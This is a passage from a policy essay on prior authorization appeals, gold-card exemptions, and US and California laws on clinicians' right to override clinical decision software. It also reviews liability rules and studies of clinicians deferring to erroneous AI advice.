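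The inspector general's figure and the overturn rate also measure slightly different things. Suppose the patient whose record described her as too tired for therapy completes her two full sessions only after the refusal, and her doctor appeals with the new note. If the insurer then approves the stay, the reversal counts in the overturn rate, even though the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. The same is true when a doctor's office forgets to attach a scan. KFF mentions that missing documents may explain the high rate, but insurers don't have to report why they reverse a decision.

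If half of the reversals came from late documents or new evidence, the insurers' proven errors would fall to under 5 percent of denials. The delay would still matter to those patients. If a missing scan was already in the hospital's system, a reviewer with time to ask for it could have prevented the denial.

Partial reversals also make the reversal rate harder to interpret. If an insurer approves ten of fourteen requested therapy sessions, then allows two more on appeal, it has partly overturned its denial, but the patient is still two sessions short. Insurers may also reverse some denials for commercial reasons, because arguing over a cheap test can cost more than paying for it.

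The Medicare Advantage rule, one of the laws that require a clinician to review denials, was in force throughout 2024, yet insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal. Some of those denials were not made on medical grounds, and some of the files had changed before the appeal was decided. But in many of the other cases, the first reviewer probably lacked information, time or expertise that the second one had.

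### What appealing costs the clinician

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,000 practising physicians in December 2025. On average, each handled 40 prior authorizations a week, which took them and their staff 13 hours, or about 20 minutes per authorization. Two in five employed staff who worked only on prior authorizations. A doctor who appeals a denial spends additional time, usually unpaid, while the benefit goes to the patient.

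Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026) lists the reasons physicians gave in 2025 for not appealing denials. Based on past experience, 59 percent expected to lose, while 52 percent lacked staff time and 49 percent said the patient could not wait. In the AMA's survey of the previous year, only one physician in five reported always appealing.

The first of these reasons fits badly with an overturn rate of 80.7 percent. Doctors may be too pessimistic, and if so, publishing each insurer's overturn rate could persuade more of them to appeal. But the survey covers all their patients, and marketplace insurers overturned only 43 percent of appealed denials in 2025. Doctors may also know which of their cases are hopeless. The same selection effect would then make the unappealed denials sounder than the appealed ones.

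The AMA campaigns against prior authorization, and it drew its earlier sample from an online panel of physicians who complete such requests in a typical week. Its figures are better evidence of what these doctors experience than of how often insurers make mistakes. For example, 16 percent of physicians who take part in peer-to-peer reviews said the insurer's "peer" often or always had the right qualifications. In the 2024 survey, which produced the same 16 percent, most of the other physicians answered "sometimes" or "rarely", so the figure does not mean that 84 percent of the insurers' doctors were unqualified.

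Even so, the answer counts against peer-to-peer review as a protection for clinical judgment. A doctor from an unrelated field may not be able to tell whether a rehabilitation specialist is right about stroke recovery. Texas therefore requires the insurer's doctor to have a similar specialty, but its insurance regulator has heard complaints about delays and about physicians from the wrong field. In West's *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers' Pledge*, Bradford Holland, an ear, nose and throat specialist who heads the Texas Medical Association, describes difficulties in scheduling these reviews. A surgeon who is operating when the insurer's doctor is free may lose her chance to argue the case directly.

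When a doctor's call persuades the insurer before it decides, there is also no denial to count. An insurer that proposes many bad refusals and withdraws them after such calls could report the same denial rate as one that approved the requests at once. Neither the denial rate nor the overturn rate would include the time doctors lost on the calls.

Free tools such as Fight Health Insurance, which the software engineer Holden Karau launched in 2024, turn a denial notice into a draft appeal letter. A doctor still has to check the draft, since an invented symptom or study could cause a valid appeal to fail. Faster drafting eases the shortage of staff time, but it does not help patients who cannot wait or doctors whose peer-to-peer call is with the wrong specialist.

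Insurers could afford to review many more appeals than they do now, though they might fear a surge in automated ones. If the number of Medicare Advantage appeals doubled and each additional appeal took a doctor half an hour to review, insurers would need about 130 more full-time reviewers. At the $300,000 a year assumed earlier for each reviewer, that would cost the industry about $39 million a year. Making appeals easier would also help show what the unappealed denials are like. If the overturn rate stayed near 80 percent as many more people appealed, the lower rows of the table would become more plausible.

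### Gold cards

A "gold card" exempts clinicians from prior authorization if the insurer has approved nearly all of their past requests. This avoids the main weakness of appeals, because patients get care without waiting and clinicians have no denial to dispute. At least ten states require insurers to offer such exemptions.

Under the Texas law, a clinician qualifies for an exemption for a service if she made at least five requests for that service during the evaluation period and the insurer approved at least 90 percent of them. The insurer must evaluate her record every year without her having to apply, and it can withdraw an exemption only in January. If it refuses or withdraws the exemption, she can take her own appeal, separate from any patient's, directly to an independent reviewer at the insurer's expense.

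The state regulator testified in 2025 that only 3 percent of Texas providers had qualified for an exemption under the state's gold card law, according to MDedge's *State-Mandated ‘Gold Card’ Programs to Ease Prior Authorization Burdens Offer Little Relief*. The law covers only about a fifth of the state's insurance market. It excludes Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and self-insured employer plans, so an exempt doctor still has to request approval for many patients.

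The main obstacle to an exemption is probably the five-request minimum rather than the 90 percent threshold. If an insurer refused requests at random at the marketplace average of 18 percent, a doctor who made five would have a 37 percent chance of getting them all approved. Since only 3 percent qualified, most clinicians probably never made five requests for the same service to the same insurer in the six months that the law originally allowed. A 2025 amendment extended the period to a year and counts requests under the insurer's other plans, which should help. It also requires insurers to report their exemptions annually.

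UnitedHealthcare runs its own national gold card programme for medical groups, which requires at least ten eligible requests a year and an approval rate of 92 percent, after appeals, in each of two years. Becker's *UnitedHealthcare grows gold card program* reports that the number of qualifying groups grew by more than 40 percent in 2025, but without the starting number it is hard to know how many doctors this affects. Henry's *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers' prior authorization promises* reports that only 5 percent of physicians told the AMA they contracted with plans offering such exemptions, down from 10 percent a year earlier. Some of the others may not know which programmes their insurers run.

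Gold cards could also influence the judgment they are meant to protect. In Texas, if an insurer persuades a doctor to change a request from five days in hospital to three, the insurer evaluates her on the outcome of the changed request. If she insists on five days, she risks a denial on her record. A doctor close to the 90 percent threshold therefore has a reason to ask for what the insurer usually approves. Her requests for patients with unusual needs, for whom clinical discretion matters most, are the ones likely to be denied and count against her.

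Ravi Gupta, a physician at Johns Hopkins who studies prior authorization, told MDedge that large medical groups have more staff to help them qualify for exemptions, and that exempt doctors may become "more indiscriminate" in what they recommend. Insurers share the second concern. An official of their Texas association testified that restricting prior authorization could raise premiums by 5.6 to 16.7 percent. That estimate seems a poor guide to the cost of exempting 3 percent of clinicians, because it comes from an interested party and covers restrictions on prior authorization in general.

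### What insurers promised in 2025

Insurers can reasonably argue that most requests cause little trouble. They fully approved more than 90 percent of Medicare Advantage requests in 2024, and the median response time for a standard request in 2025 was about a day. In a survey by the insurer Aetna, 65 percent of providers agreed that prior authorization has a legitimate role, according to Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026). This is compatible with the AMA's findings, because a doctor can accept prior authorization in principle and still resent how insurers apply it.

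In June 2025, around 60 insurers pledged to improve prior authorization. AHIP and BCBSA's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation by the two main trade associations to state regulators, lists six commitments. Insurers would require fewer approvals, explain denials clearly, and honour a previous plan's approval for 90 days when a patient changes insurer. They would also standardize electronic requests and, by 2027, give at least 80 percent of approvals in real time. A licensed and qualified clinician would review every denial made on clinical grounds.

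The associations say that the last commitment "reflects existing practices". If they are right, it gives patients nothing new. But only 24 percent of the AMA's physicians agreed that suitably qualified clinicians were consistently doing these reviews. Neither side has published the reviewers' qualifications with a sample of their decisions, which would be the obvious way to settle this. The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* objects that other promises restate existing law, and that each insurer can set its own target for reducing approvals.

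Insurers had dropped about 11 percent of the approvals they required in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Health Insurers Pare Back Some Prior-Approval Requirements* (2026). The associations estimate that this means 6.5 million fewer requests a year if nothing else changes, with a reduction of more than 15 percent in Medicare Advantage. These are the industry's own figures, and they count changes made since January 2024, almost a year and a half before the pledge, so some of the reduction would have happened without it.

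Requiring approval for fewer services does not necessarily reduce denials. The associations say that insurers mainly dropped the requirement for services with clear guidelines and "strong utilization patterns", which insurers presumably nearly always approved. Suppose an insurer receives 100 requests and refuses 8. If it stops requiring approval for 11 that it would have approved anyway, it still refuses 8, and its denial rate rises from 8 to 9 percent. Doctors would save time, but the patients it refuses would be no better off.

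Only a third of the physicians in the AMA's survey expected the pledge to make a meaningful difference. They answered in December 2025, when only one of its six commitments, the one on clinician review, was in effect, so they were predicting the results of the other five. They had experience to draw on, since insurers had promised many of the same things in 2018, and 84 percent of the physicians said that approval requirements for prescription drugs had grown over the past five years. The new commitment to require fewer approvals covers medical services but not prescription drugs.

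## Rights to override software when treating patients

An appeal may get the stroke patient her rehabilitation, but it doesn't help the nurse at her bedside, who has to respond to the hospital's alert now. The alert warns that the patient is deteriorating, but the nurse thinks it is wrong and suspects a loose sensor. She can probably dismiss it with a few clicks, but whether she does depends on the consequences she might face.

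### What stops a clinician from overriding

A hospital may require nurses to get a supervisor's permission before overriding an alert. If the alert starts a protocol of blood tests and fluids by default, and the supervisor takes twenty minutes to call back, the patient gets the software's treatment while the nurse waits. The supervisor may catch a mistaken override, but the rule doesn't guard against accepting a false alert, because that requires no permission.

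Documentation can also make overriding an alert slower than accepting it. Suppose accepting takes one click, but overriding takes a minute because the nurse must choose a reason and type a sentence. If she overrides 20 alerts in a shift, she spends 20 minutes doing so. A note of her reasons is useful to the next nurse and may help her defend her decision in court, so a sensible hospital would shorten the form rather than abolish it.

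A nurse may also fear discipline for overriding the software. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, the California legislator Liz Ortega describes a "double bind" in which workers take the blame if they follow the software and it is wrong, but risk retaliation if they override it. If a patient deteriorates after the nurse dismisses a warning, the family's lawyer can show a jury the timestamped warning.

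A legal right to override software would stop employers from requiring clinicians to get someone else's agreement first. It would do little to reduce documentation, which hospitals need for their own purposes. It could forbid employers from disciplining clinicians for overrides, but a disciplined clinician would still need some way to show why her employer had acted. Fear of lawsuits is harder to relieve. Protecting clinicians from liability would deny compensation to patients they had carelessly harmed, and none of the bills below offers that protection.

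Nurses in California were asking for a right to override software before the current generation of AI. The California Nurses Association's fact sheet *AB 858 Protecting Patients from Biased or Inaccurate Medical Algorithms* (2021) describes a bill to protect workers who asked to override a hospital's algorithm, train them in new technology and involve them in designing it. The state's hospital association opposed the bill. Hawthorne (2021), in *Senate Floor Alert*, described it as letting nurses and clinicians override algorithms "used for best clinical practices". If the algorithms do reflect best practice, most overrides are mistakes. The nurses answer that a practice that is best for most patients can still be wrong for a particular patient. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2022) records that both houses passed the bill in August 2022 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

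### The federal Right to Override Act

The most complete version of the right is in the *Right to Override Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It went to the Senate's health committee and will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill covers more people than its title suggests. It defines an override as any decision contrary to the software's output, and its "health care professionals" include people who make coverage decisions for a health plan. An insurer's care coordinator who extended a nursing home stay past the predicted discharge date would have the same protection as a nurse who dismissed an alert. So would a doctor who treats patients at a hospital but isn't employed there. The bill also applies to software that doesn't use machine learning, since its definition includes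 algorithms built from clinical guidelines.

Every employer that used such software would need a written policy letting professionals override it "in a timely manner" when, in their own judgment at the time, doing so was appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. A rule that made a nurse wait twenty minutes for a supervisor would probably violate this, though the bill does not expressly forbid requiring permission. It also does not limit how much an employer may ask a clinician to write down.

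Employers would also have to train clinicians in how the software was developed, where it may be biased, and when and how to override it. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including union members where there is a union, would meet at least quarterly to review how the policy was working. The committee could only advise the employer, which would have to read its findings but could keep software even if every nurse on the committee wanted it removed.

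The policy must prohibit sharing data that shows who overrode the software, including group figures that could let a reader infer the names. The ban would cover an override rate for a ward with two night nurses. The employer could still study how well the software performs, tell a patient about a decision in her care, and disclose the data in a malpractice case or other legal proceeding.

However, the bill restricts only the sharing of data, not its collection. It is also unclear whether a hospital "shares" data when its own ward manager opens a dashboard. Under a narrow reading, the manager could keep monitoring each nurse's override rate. A broad reading would protect nurses better, but it could also prevent the hospital from finding out that a nurse regularly dismisses accurate warnings.

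The protection from retaliation is clearer. An employer could not take adverse action against a professional because of an override consistent with the policy rules. Adverse action includes dismissal, a bad performance review, a lost promotion, a more burdensome schedule and the loss of a doctor's right to admit patients. For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. The worker must show that the override contributed to the employer's action, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the override. A hospital that dismissed the nurse a week after an override, citing two late arrivals, would need to show that it dismisses other nurses for two late arrivals.

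The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each act of retaliation, or ten times that for repeat violations. Workers could also sue for as much as three times their losses, even if their employment contracts had an arbitration clause. The health department's civil rights office, not the Labor Department, would enforce the duties on policies, training and committees, and state attorneys general could enforce the whole act.

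Under one short provision, the bill does not protect a professional from a malpractice claim over care she provided by overriding the software. The patient could still sue the nurse over an honest override, even though her employer could not punish her for it.

### How California's AB 1979 became weaker

California has enacted a milder rule, Assembly Bill 1979, which takes effect in January 2027. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, whose main provision changed twice before enactment.

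As of early April 2026, the bill would have prohibited health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to replace a licensed professional's judgment, for example in assessing patients, educating them or handing them over to another clinician. The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, told legislators that this would rule out useful tools even under a doctor's direct supervision, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026). The committee proposed a version of the sole-basis rule used in insurance. Providers would have to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on software and that a professional exercised independent judgment in approving each one.

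The hospitals still objected. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk (2026) argued on behalf of their association that a hospital cannot "ensure" independent judgment, because only the individual clinician can exercise it. This is partly right, since a hospital cannot tell whether a nurse is thinking when she clicks "accept". But it controls her caseload, the design of the alert and the consequences of disagreeing, and the law could have made it responsible for those.

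By July the duty had reached its final wording, which appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). Providers must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgment when software informs a patient's care. "Retains the ability" weakens the bill more than "reasonable steps" does. Under the April wording, a hospital could have been in breach if a nurse accepted every recommendation without thought. The final act requires only that the hospital take reasonable steps to leave her free to disagree, even if she never does. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes the act as requiring steps to ensure that a clinician "exercises" judgment, which is closer to the April wording.

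The act does not define "reasonable steps". A hospital that required a supervisor's permission for every override, or disciplined nurses for disagreeing with the software, would have trouble claiming that its nurses could still use their own judgment. It would be harder to decide whether a hospital had complied if it wrote a good policy but then assigned each nurse three hundred alerts.

Enforcement also became vaguer. The April text made hospitals and clinics that violated it subject to the penalties in their licensing law, and classed any violation as unfair competition. The final text omits both remedies. It places violations by physicians under the state medical boards and lets licensing boards seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. It preserves the regulators' other powers, and California's general law against unlawful business practices may still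 apply, but the act gives nurses no right of their own to sue.

A separate, stricter provision bars providers from using AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. This partly repeats existing law, since only a licensed human being may practise medicine in California, as the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains. The provision is useful in practice because it applies directly to the hospital that deploys the software and covers nursing and other licensed work.

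### Kaiser's screening of mental health patients

In 2026 a union complained about a tool that Kaiser Permanente uses to screen people seeking mental health care. AB 1979 was not yet in effect, but the dispute is a useful test of what it will prohibit.

Suppose a woman answers an online questionnaire about her mood and sleep, and the system offers her a routine appointment in two weeks. A therapist on the phone might have noticed that she could barely finish a sentence. The act forbids software alone from deciding that she can wait if judging the urgency of her condition requires a licence. It also forbids an unlicensed operator from asking her the questions and following the software's instructions. But if a therapist reads her answers and makes the decision, Kaiser need only take reasonable steps to keep the therapist free to disagree with the software.

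Kaiser could argue that the tool only books appointments. The act excludes appointment systems from its definition of clinical decision support, but only to the extent that their work does not require a licence. The exclusion also does not affect the ban on independent performance, which covers any tool that includes AI. The dispute would therefore depend on whether sorting these patients is clinical work.

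Two other defences look stronger. The act defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output, so a fixed questionnaire that adds up points may not count as AI. The act applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices but does not mention health plans. Kaiser includes a health plan, hospitals and medical groups, so the second defence may depend on which of them runs the screening.

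Senate Bill 903, which Newsom vetoed, would have dealt with this situation more directly by requiring a licensed professional to review and approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage in psychotherapy. Opponents said that clinicians would have to keep signing off on routine AI activity, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. Newsom thought the bill was so broad that it would harm legitimate tools. He signed Senate Bill 503, which requires developers and users of clinical decision support to look for biased effects and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Developers must also give hospitals information about a system's training data and its performance in evaluation, which could help a clinician decide when to distrust the system.

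### AB 2575 and the reasons for its veto

Ortega's AB 2575 addressed the nurse's fear of her employer. It would have prohibited employers from retaliating against direct patient care workers for overriding the software or relying on it. Covering reliance was an advantage over the federal bill, since Ortega's double bind involves both choices. Workers could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law.

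Legislators weakened this bill too. In April it would have required employers to tell workers about each tool's inputs, limits and validation, usually 90 days before introducing it. Successive summaries kept by CalMatters show that legislators reduced this duty to providing information on request and then removed it. They also added the word "solely" to the ban on retaliation, in amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) presents as a response to critics' concerns.

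Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, the day he signed AB 1979. According to Holland & Knight, he objected that the word "solely" set an impractical standard of proof and that the Labor Commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

His criticism of "solely" is sound, but it is a poor argument for leaving nurses with no protection. A hospital that wanted to punish an override could usually find a second reason, such as late paperwork, and the worker would then lose the case. The word creates the same weakness in laws on insurance denials, where a doctor's quick agreement can count as a second basis. Legislators could have replaced it with the federal bill's test, which requires only that the override contributed to the punishment. That would have made the law more useful to nurses, though hospitals would have liked it less.

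The objection that the Labor Commissioner lacks clinical expertise is more serious. Suppose the nurse dismisses an accurate alert without going to the bedside, and the patient dies. The hospital can discipline her for failing to examine the patient, and a labour official can understand that. Now suppose she examined the patient carefully, but misread the signs and dismissed the alert. The hospital says she fell below the standard of care, and she says it is punishing her for overriding the software. Resolving the dispute requires deciding whether a competent nurse could have made the same judgment, which the Commissioner is poorly placed to do.

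California could have let the commissioner ask the relevant licensing board for an opinion. The federal bill mostly avoids the problem because its test is whether the professional honestly judged the override appropriate. But that test also protects some honest but bad decisions from discipline, and hospitals have good reason to want to correct those decisions.

Hospitals made a broader version of this argument. The California Hospital Association's coalition letter to senators, *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), said that providers would face liability for addressing a clinician's error through peer review or discipline, and so could not deal with harmful overrides. That overstates the bill, which by April already specified that workers still had to meet the standard of care, and the word "solely" left employers plenty of room to discipline them. The hospitals' claim is also hard to reconcile with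 the governor's objection, because if violations of the ban were nearly impossible to prove, it would rarely stop a hospital from disciplining anyone.

| Obstacle | Right to Override Act (pending) | AB 1979 (from January 2027) | AB 2575 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's permission | Clinician must be able to override in a timely manner | Employer must take reasonable steps to preserve the ability to judge | Declared a policy of free judgment |
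| Documentation | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Discipline | Prohibited if the override was a reason | No express rule | Prohibited if the override was the only reason |
| Lawsuit by the patient | No protection | No protection | No protection, but developers would have stayed liable too |

Newsom also signed SB 947, a general law on automated employment decisions, but it does not create a right to override clinical software.

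### Why doctors and nurses took different sides

Physicians' organisations opposed bills about protecting clinical judgment, possibly because doctors already have much of the freedom that nurses were asking for. An emergency physician at Kaiser told Capitol Weekly that they often want to delete much of what an AI tool suggests about diagnosis and treatment. Supervisors do not seem to prevent the physician from doing so.

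Doctors are also employers, and both bills imposed duties on their offices. They may have worried about their authority over nurses too. If a doctor accepts the software's recommendation and signs an order for fluids, a nurse who withholds them is departing from a doctor's order, and a right to override software does not clearly cover that. A ban on retaliation could still lead to a dispute between them over whether she had overridden the software or the doctor.

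The nurses' union bases its argument on nurses' duty to speak up for patients. Sandy Reding, its president, calls nurses "the last line of defense" in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*. The union movement also has an interest in employment, and in the same statement the head of California's labour federation says that AB 2575 ensures AI tools "do not replace our jobs". A law can protect both jobs and patients, but the two aims conflict when software does a task more safely than the person it replaces.

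Technology companies focused on scope. TechNet, an industry group, and its allies argued that radiologists have used software to detect tumours for years, and that it has in a sense already "replaced" part of their judgment. This was a good objection to the early ban on replacement, which could have discouraged useful tools. It is weaker against a right to override, because radiologists who may reject the software's findings can still use the software. Medical device makers added that federal regulators already supervise many of these products.

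The final wording of AB 1979 satisfied some of its opponents. California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association as "Neutral as Amended", and the California Medical Association, an opponent in April, is not on the list of opponents that the Medical Board circulated in August. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported in September that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies had called the definition of AI too broad. Hospitals could probably accept the act because it requires little that a careful hospital does not already do. They opposed AB 2575 to the end because it would have limited what they could do to an employee.

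### Who is liable when the patient is harmed

A patient who sues a clinician for malpractice must generally show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. The standard is what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in similar circumstances. Whether the clinician followed the software does not by itself determine whether she met that standard. An alert recommending fluids is a weak excuse for a nurse who starts them when the chart plainly shows that the patient's heart cannot cope with them. If she rejects an alert after a proper examination, she may have met the standard even if the alert turns out to be right.

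The hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence and may also be at fault for choosing or maintaining the software badly. A developer may be liable for a defective product, but it can argue that the clinician's failure to override was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that relieves it of liability for the harm. AB 2575 would have barred that argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software.

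Suppose a jury thinks a faulty recommendation was 60 percent to blame for an injury and the nurse who followed it 40 percent. If the superseding-cause defence succeeds, the developer pays nothing. Without that defence, the developer pays a share of the damages, which the bill would still have let it reduce by citing the nurse's mistake. California already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but after the veto a developer can still argue that the nurse is entirely to blame.

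Newsom's two reported objections concern the ban on retaliation, not this part of the bill. The veto may matter more because he signed AB 1979, which is meant to protect professional judgment. A developer can now point out that California requires hospitals to keep clinicians free to disagree with its product, which makes it easier to present a clinician's acceptance as an independent decision. The law could therefore help the company escape responsibility for bad advice.

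Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of when clinicians risk liability for overriding software. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system recommended a treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. The recommended treatment was either standard or unusual. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. When the advice was unusual, rejecting it in favour of standard care gave the doctor no comparable protection. These results suggest that overriding the software is riskiest for doctors when they also depart from standard care, as unusual patients sometimes need them to do.

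*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI's findings affect how people judge a radiologist's liability for a missed diagnosis. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In the bleeding case, 56 percent sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73 percent when the AI had detected it. The cancer case showed the same pattern, with 65, 64 and 79 percent. Participants judged the same mistake more harshly when the AI had caught what the radiologist missed.

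In the bleeding case, telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the share who sided with the patient from 73 to 49 percent. It made no clear difference in the cancer case. Even so, a hospital that records its software's false alarms may give its clinicians useful evidence for their defence.

In real trials, jurors hear expert witnesses, receive a judge's instructions and argue with one another, whereas participants in these experiments read a short story and answered alone. The studies also describe only cases that ended badly, but those are the cases that reach court. If a nurse overrides 100 alerts and is right about 95 of them, only the other five could lead to a lawsuit.

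### Recommendations that a clinician can check

A right to override is more useful if the clinician can find out why the software made its recommendation. Federal device law encourages developers to make that possible, because decision support software qualifies for the 2016 exemption from device regulation only if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, expects developers to explain in plain language what the software is for, how it works, what data it uses and how they validated it. The clinician should also be able to see what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. This may be the most helpful information for the nurse. An alert that shows only "high risk" gives her nothing to check, but if it also shows that the warning depends on one heart rate of 140, recorded ten minutes ago, she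 can check the sensor.

Until January 2026, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options instead of a single answer. Under its relaxed guidance, it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that recommends one course of action if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This is reasonable in itself, since adding implausible treatments to a list would not improve anyone's judgment. But the developer has to decide in advance that only one option is appropriate, and patients most need a clinician to disagree when that decision is wrong for them.

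The condition has two limits as a protection for clinicians. First, software that fails it may still be sold as a regulated device. Such software includes programs that analyse medical images and, in the FDA's view, many that support urgent decisions, because a clinician has too little time to review the basis for their recommendations. The FDA then examines whether the product is safe and effective, but a nurse may still be unable to see why it raised an alarm. Second, the condition applies to the product and its maker, not to the employer, so a hospital can buy software whose recommendations are fully explained and still discipline a nurse for disagreeing with them.

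## Whether clinicians catch the software's errors

A nurse who dismisses an alert may be sparing the patient needless treatment or ignoring a real emergency. Laws that protect her right to override the software, and laws that require a doctor to approve an insurer's denial, assume that a clinician's check improves decisions on balance. Researchers have tested this assumption, often by giving doctors advice with deliberate errors, and found that doctors miss many of the errors.

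### When a check improves accuracy

Suppose software is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects its errors with probability *c* and wrongly overrides its correct outputs with probability *w*. The share of final decisions that are right is then:

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If the software is right 90 percent of the time, it makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of them fixes 40. If she also wrongly overrides 5 percent of the 900 correct outputs, she spoils 45, and accuracy falls from 90 to 89.5 percent. If she wrongly overrides only 2 percent, she spoils 18, and accuracy rises to 92.2 percent. Her review leaves accuracy unchanged when the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides, *w*, equals (1 − *a*)*c*/*a*, where *a* is the software's accuracy and *c* is the share of its errors she catches. Here, *w* is 4.4 percent.

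| Software's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected if *c* is 0.40 | Highest *w* at which review does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 200 | 80 | 10.0 percent |
| 90 percent | 100 | 40 | 4.4 percent |
| 95 percent | 50 | 20 | 2.1 percent |
| 99 percent | 10 | 4 | 0.4 percent |

The more accurate the software is, therefore, the fewer mistakes the reviewer can make before her review does more harm than good. The model compares her with software acting alone, not with a clinician working without software. It assumes that each case has one right answer and that *c* and *w* stay the same however accurate the software is. An override counts as a correction only if it leads to the right answer. Overriding an error always does so in a yes-or-no decision, but a doctor choosing among several diagnoses may replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

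The model also counts all errors as equally bad, which matters a great deal for insurance. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are proposed denials of rehabilitation. The reviewer with a *w* of 5 percent approves 45 stays that patients did not need and 40 that patients did need. Accuracy falls slightly, but ignoring the cost of her time, the review is worthwhile if a wrongful denial does at least 1.125 times as much harm as a wrongful approval. A wrongful denial probably does that much harm to a stroke patient who might never walk again without rehabilitation.

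### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into ChatGPT's recommendations for three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Because half the recommendations were unaltered, the difference on the altered cases was probably nearer 28 points. About 70 percent of the participants chose to use ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

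Every physician in that trial could consult ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made the professionals much less accurate than they were unaided.

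Radiology trainees showed a similar weakness in a breast-imaging simulation. They chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0 percent of assessments when a language model gave them correct risk estimates, but in only 67.3 percent when the estimates were deliberately wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that diagnostic accuracy fell mainly among trainees early in their residency, while that of advanced trainees stayed about the same.

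These experiments show how much harm wrong advice does, but not how often doctors reject good advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of skin disease, allows an estimate of both. In it, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with extracts from its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

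In the published counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (*a* = 0.875). The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (*c* = 0.34) and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (*w* = 0.10). Given these values of *a* and *c* in the model, review would have improved on CORA only if *w* had been below 0.048. A physician who copied every CORA answer would have scored 87.5 percent, about five points better than the group did.

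Meddling accounts for few of the 67 losses, since in 61 of them the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one. A simple explanation for the low rate of correction is that questions that are hard for software are often hard for doctors too. When CORA was wrong, the physicians' own first answers were right only 52 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent when CORA was right. Even if they had never given way to bad advice, they would have missed nearly half of CORA's errors.

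Earlier experiments found the same tendency in imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers first showed them ten cases with correct suggestions to build trust, then gave wrong suggestions in 12 of the next 40. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. These results show how far doctors can defer to software under those conditions, but they don't show how often doctors do so at work.

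Reviewers can also be more sceptical of software than of colleagues. In a breast-screening study with an unusually high share of cancers, either AI or a radiologist read each scan first, and a second reader then checked the result. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8 percent against 85.0 percent, because the software raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold and the second readers' corrections did not make up for them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* suggests adjusting the threshold.

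### Alerts in routine care

Doctors in experiments see a few dozen cases at most, while hospital staff may see that many alerts in a shift. In 2014, Nanji and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode 52.6 percent of about 157,000 medication alerts in outpatient care. Reviewers judged 53 percent of a sample of these overrides appropriate, but the share was only 12 percent for alerts about kidney function and 92 percent for alerts about allergies. A high override rate can therefore mean either that many of the alerts are poor or that clinicians are dismissing warnings they should heed.

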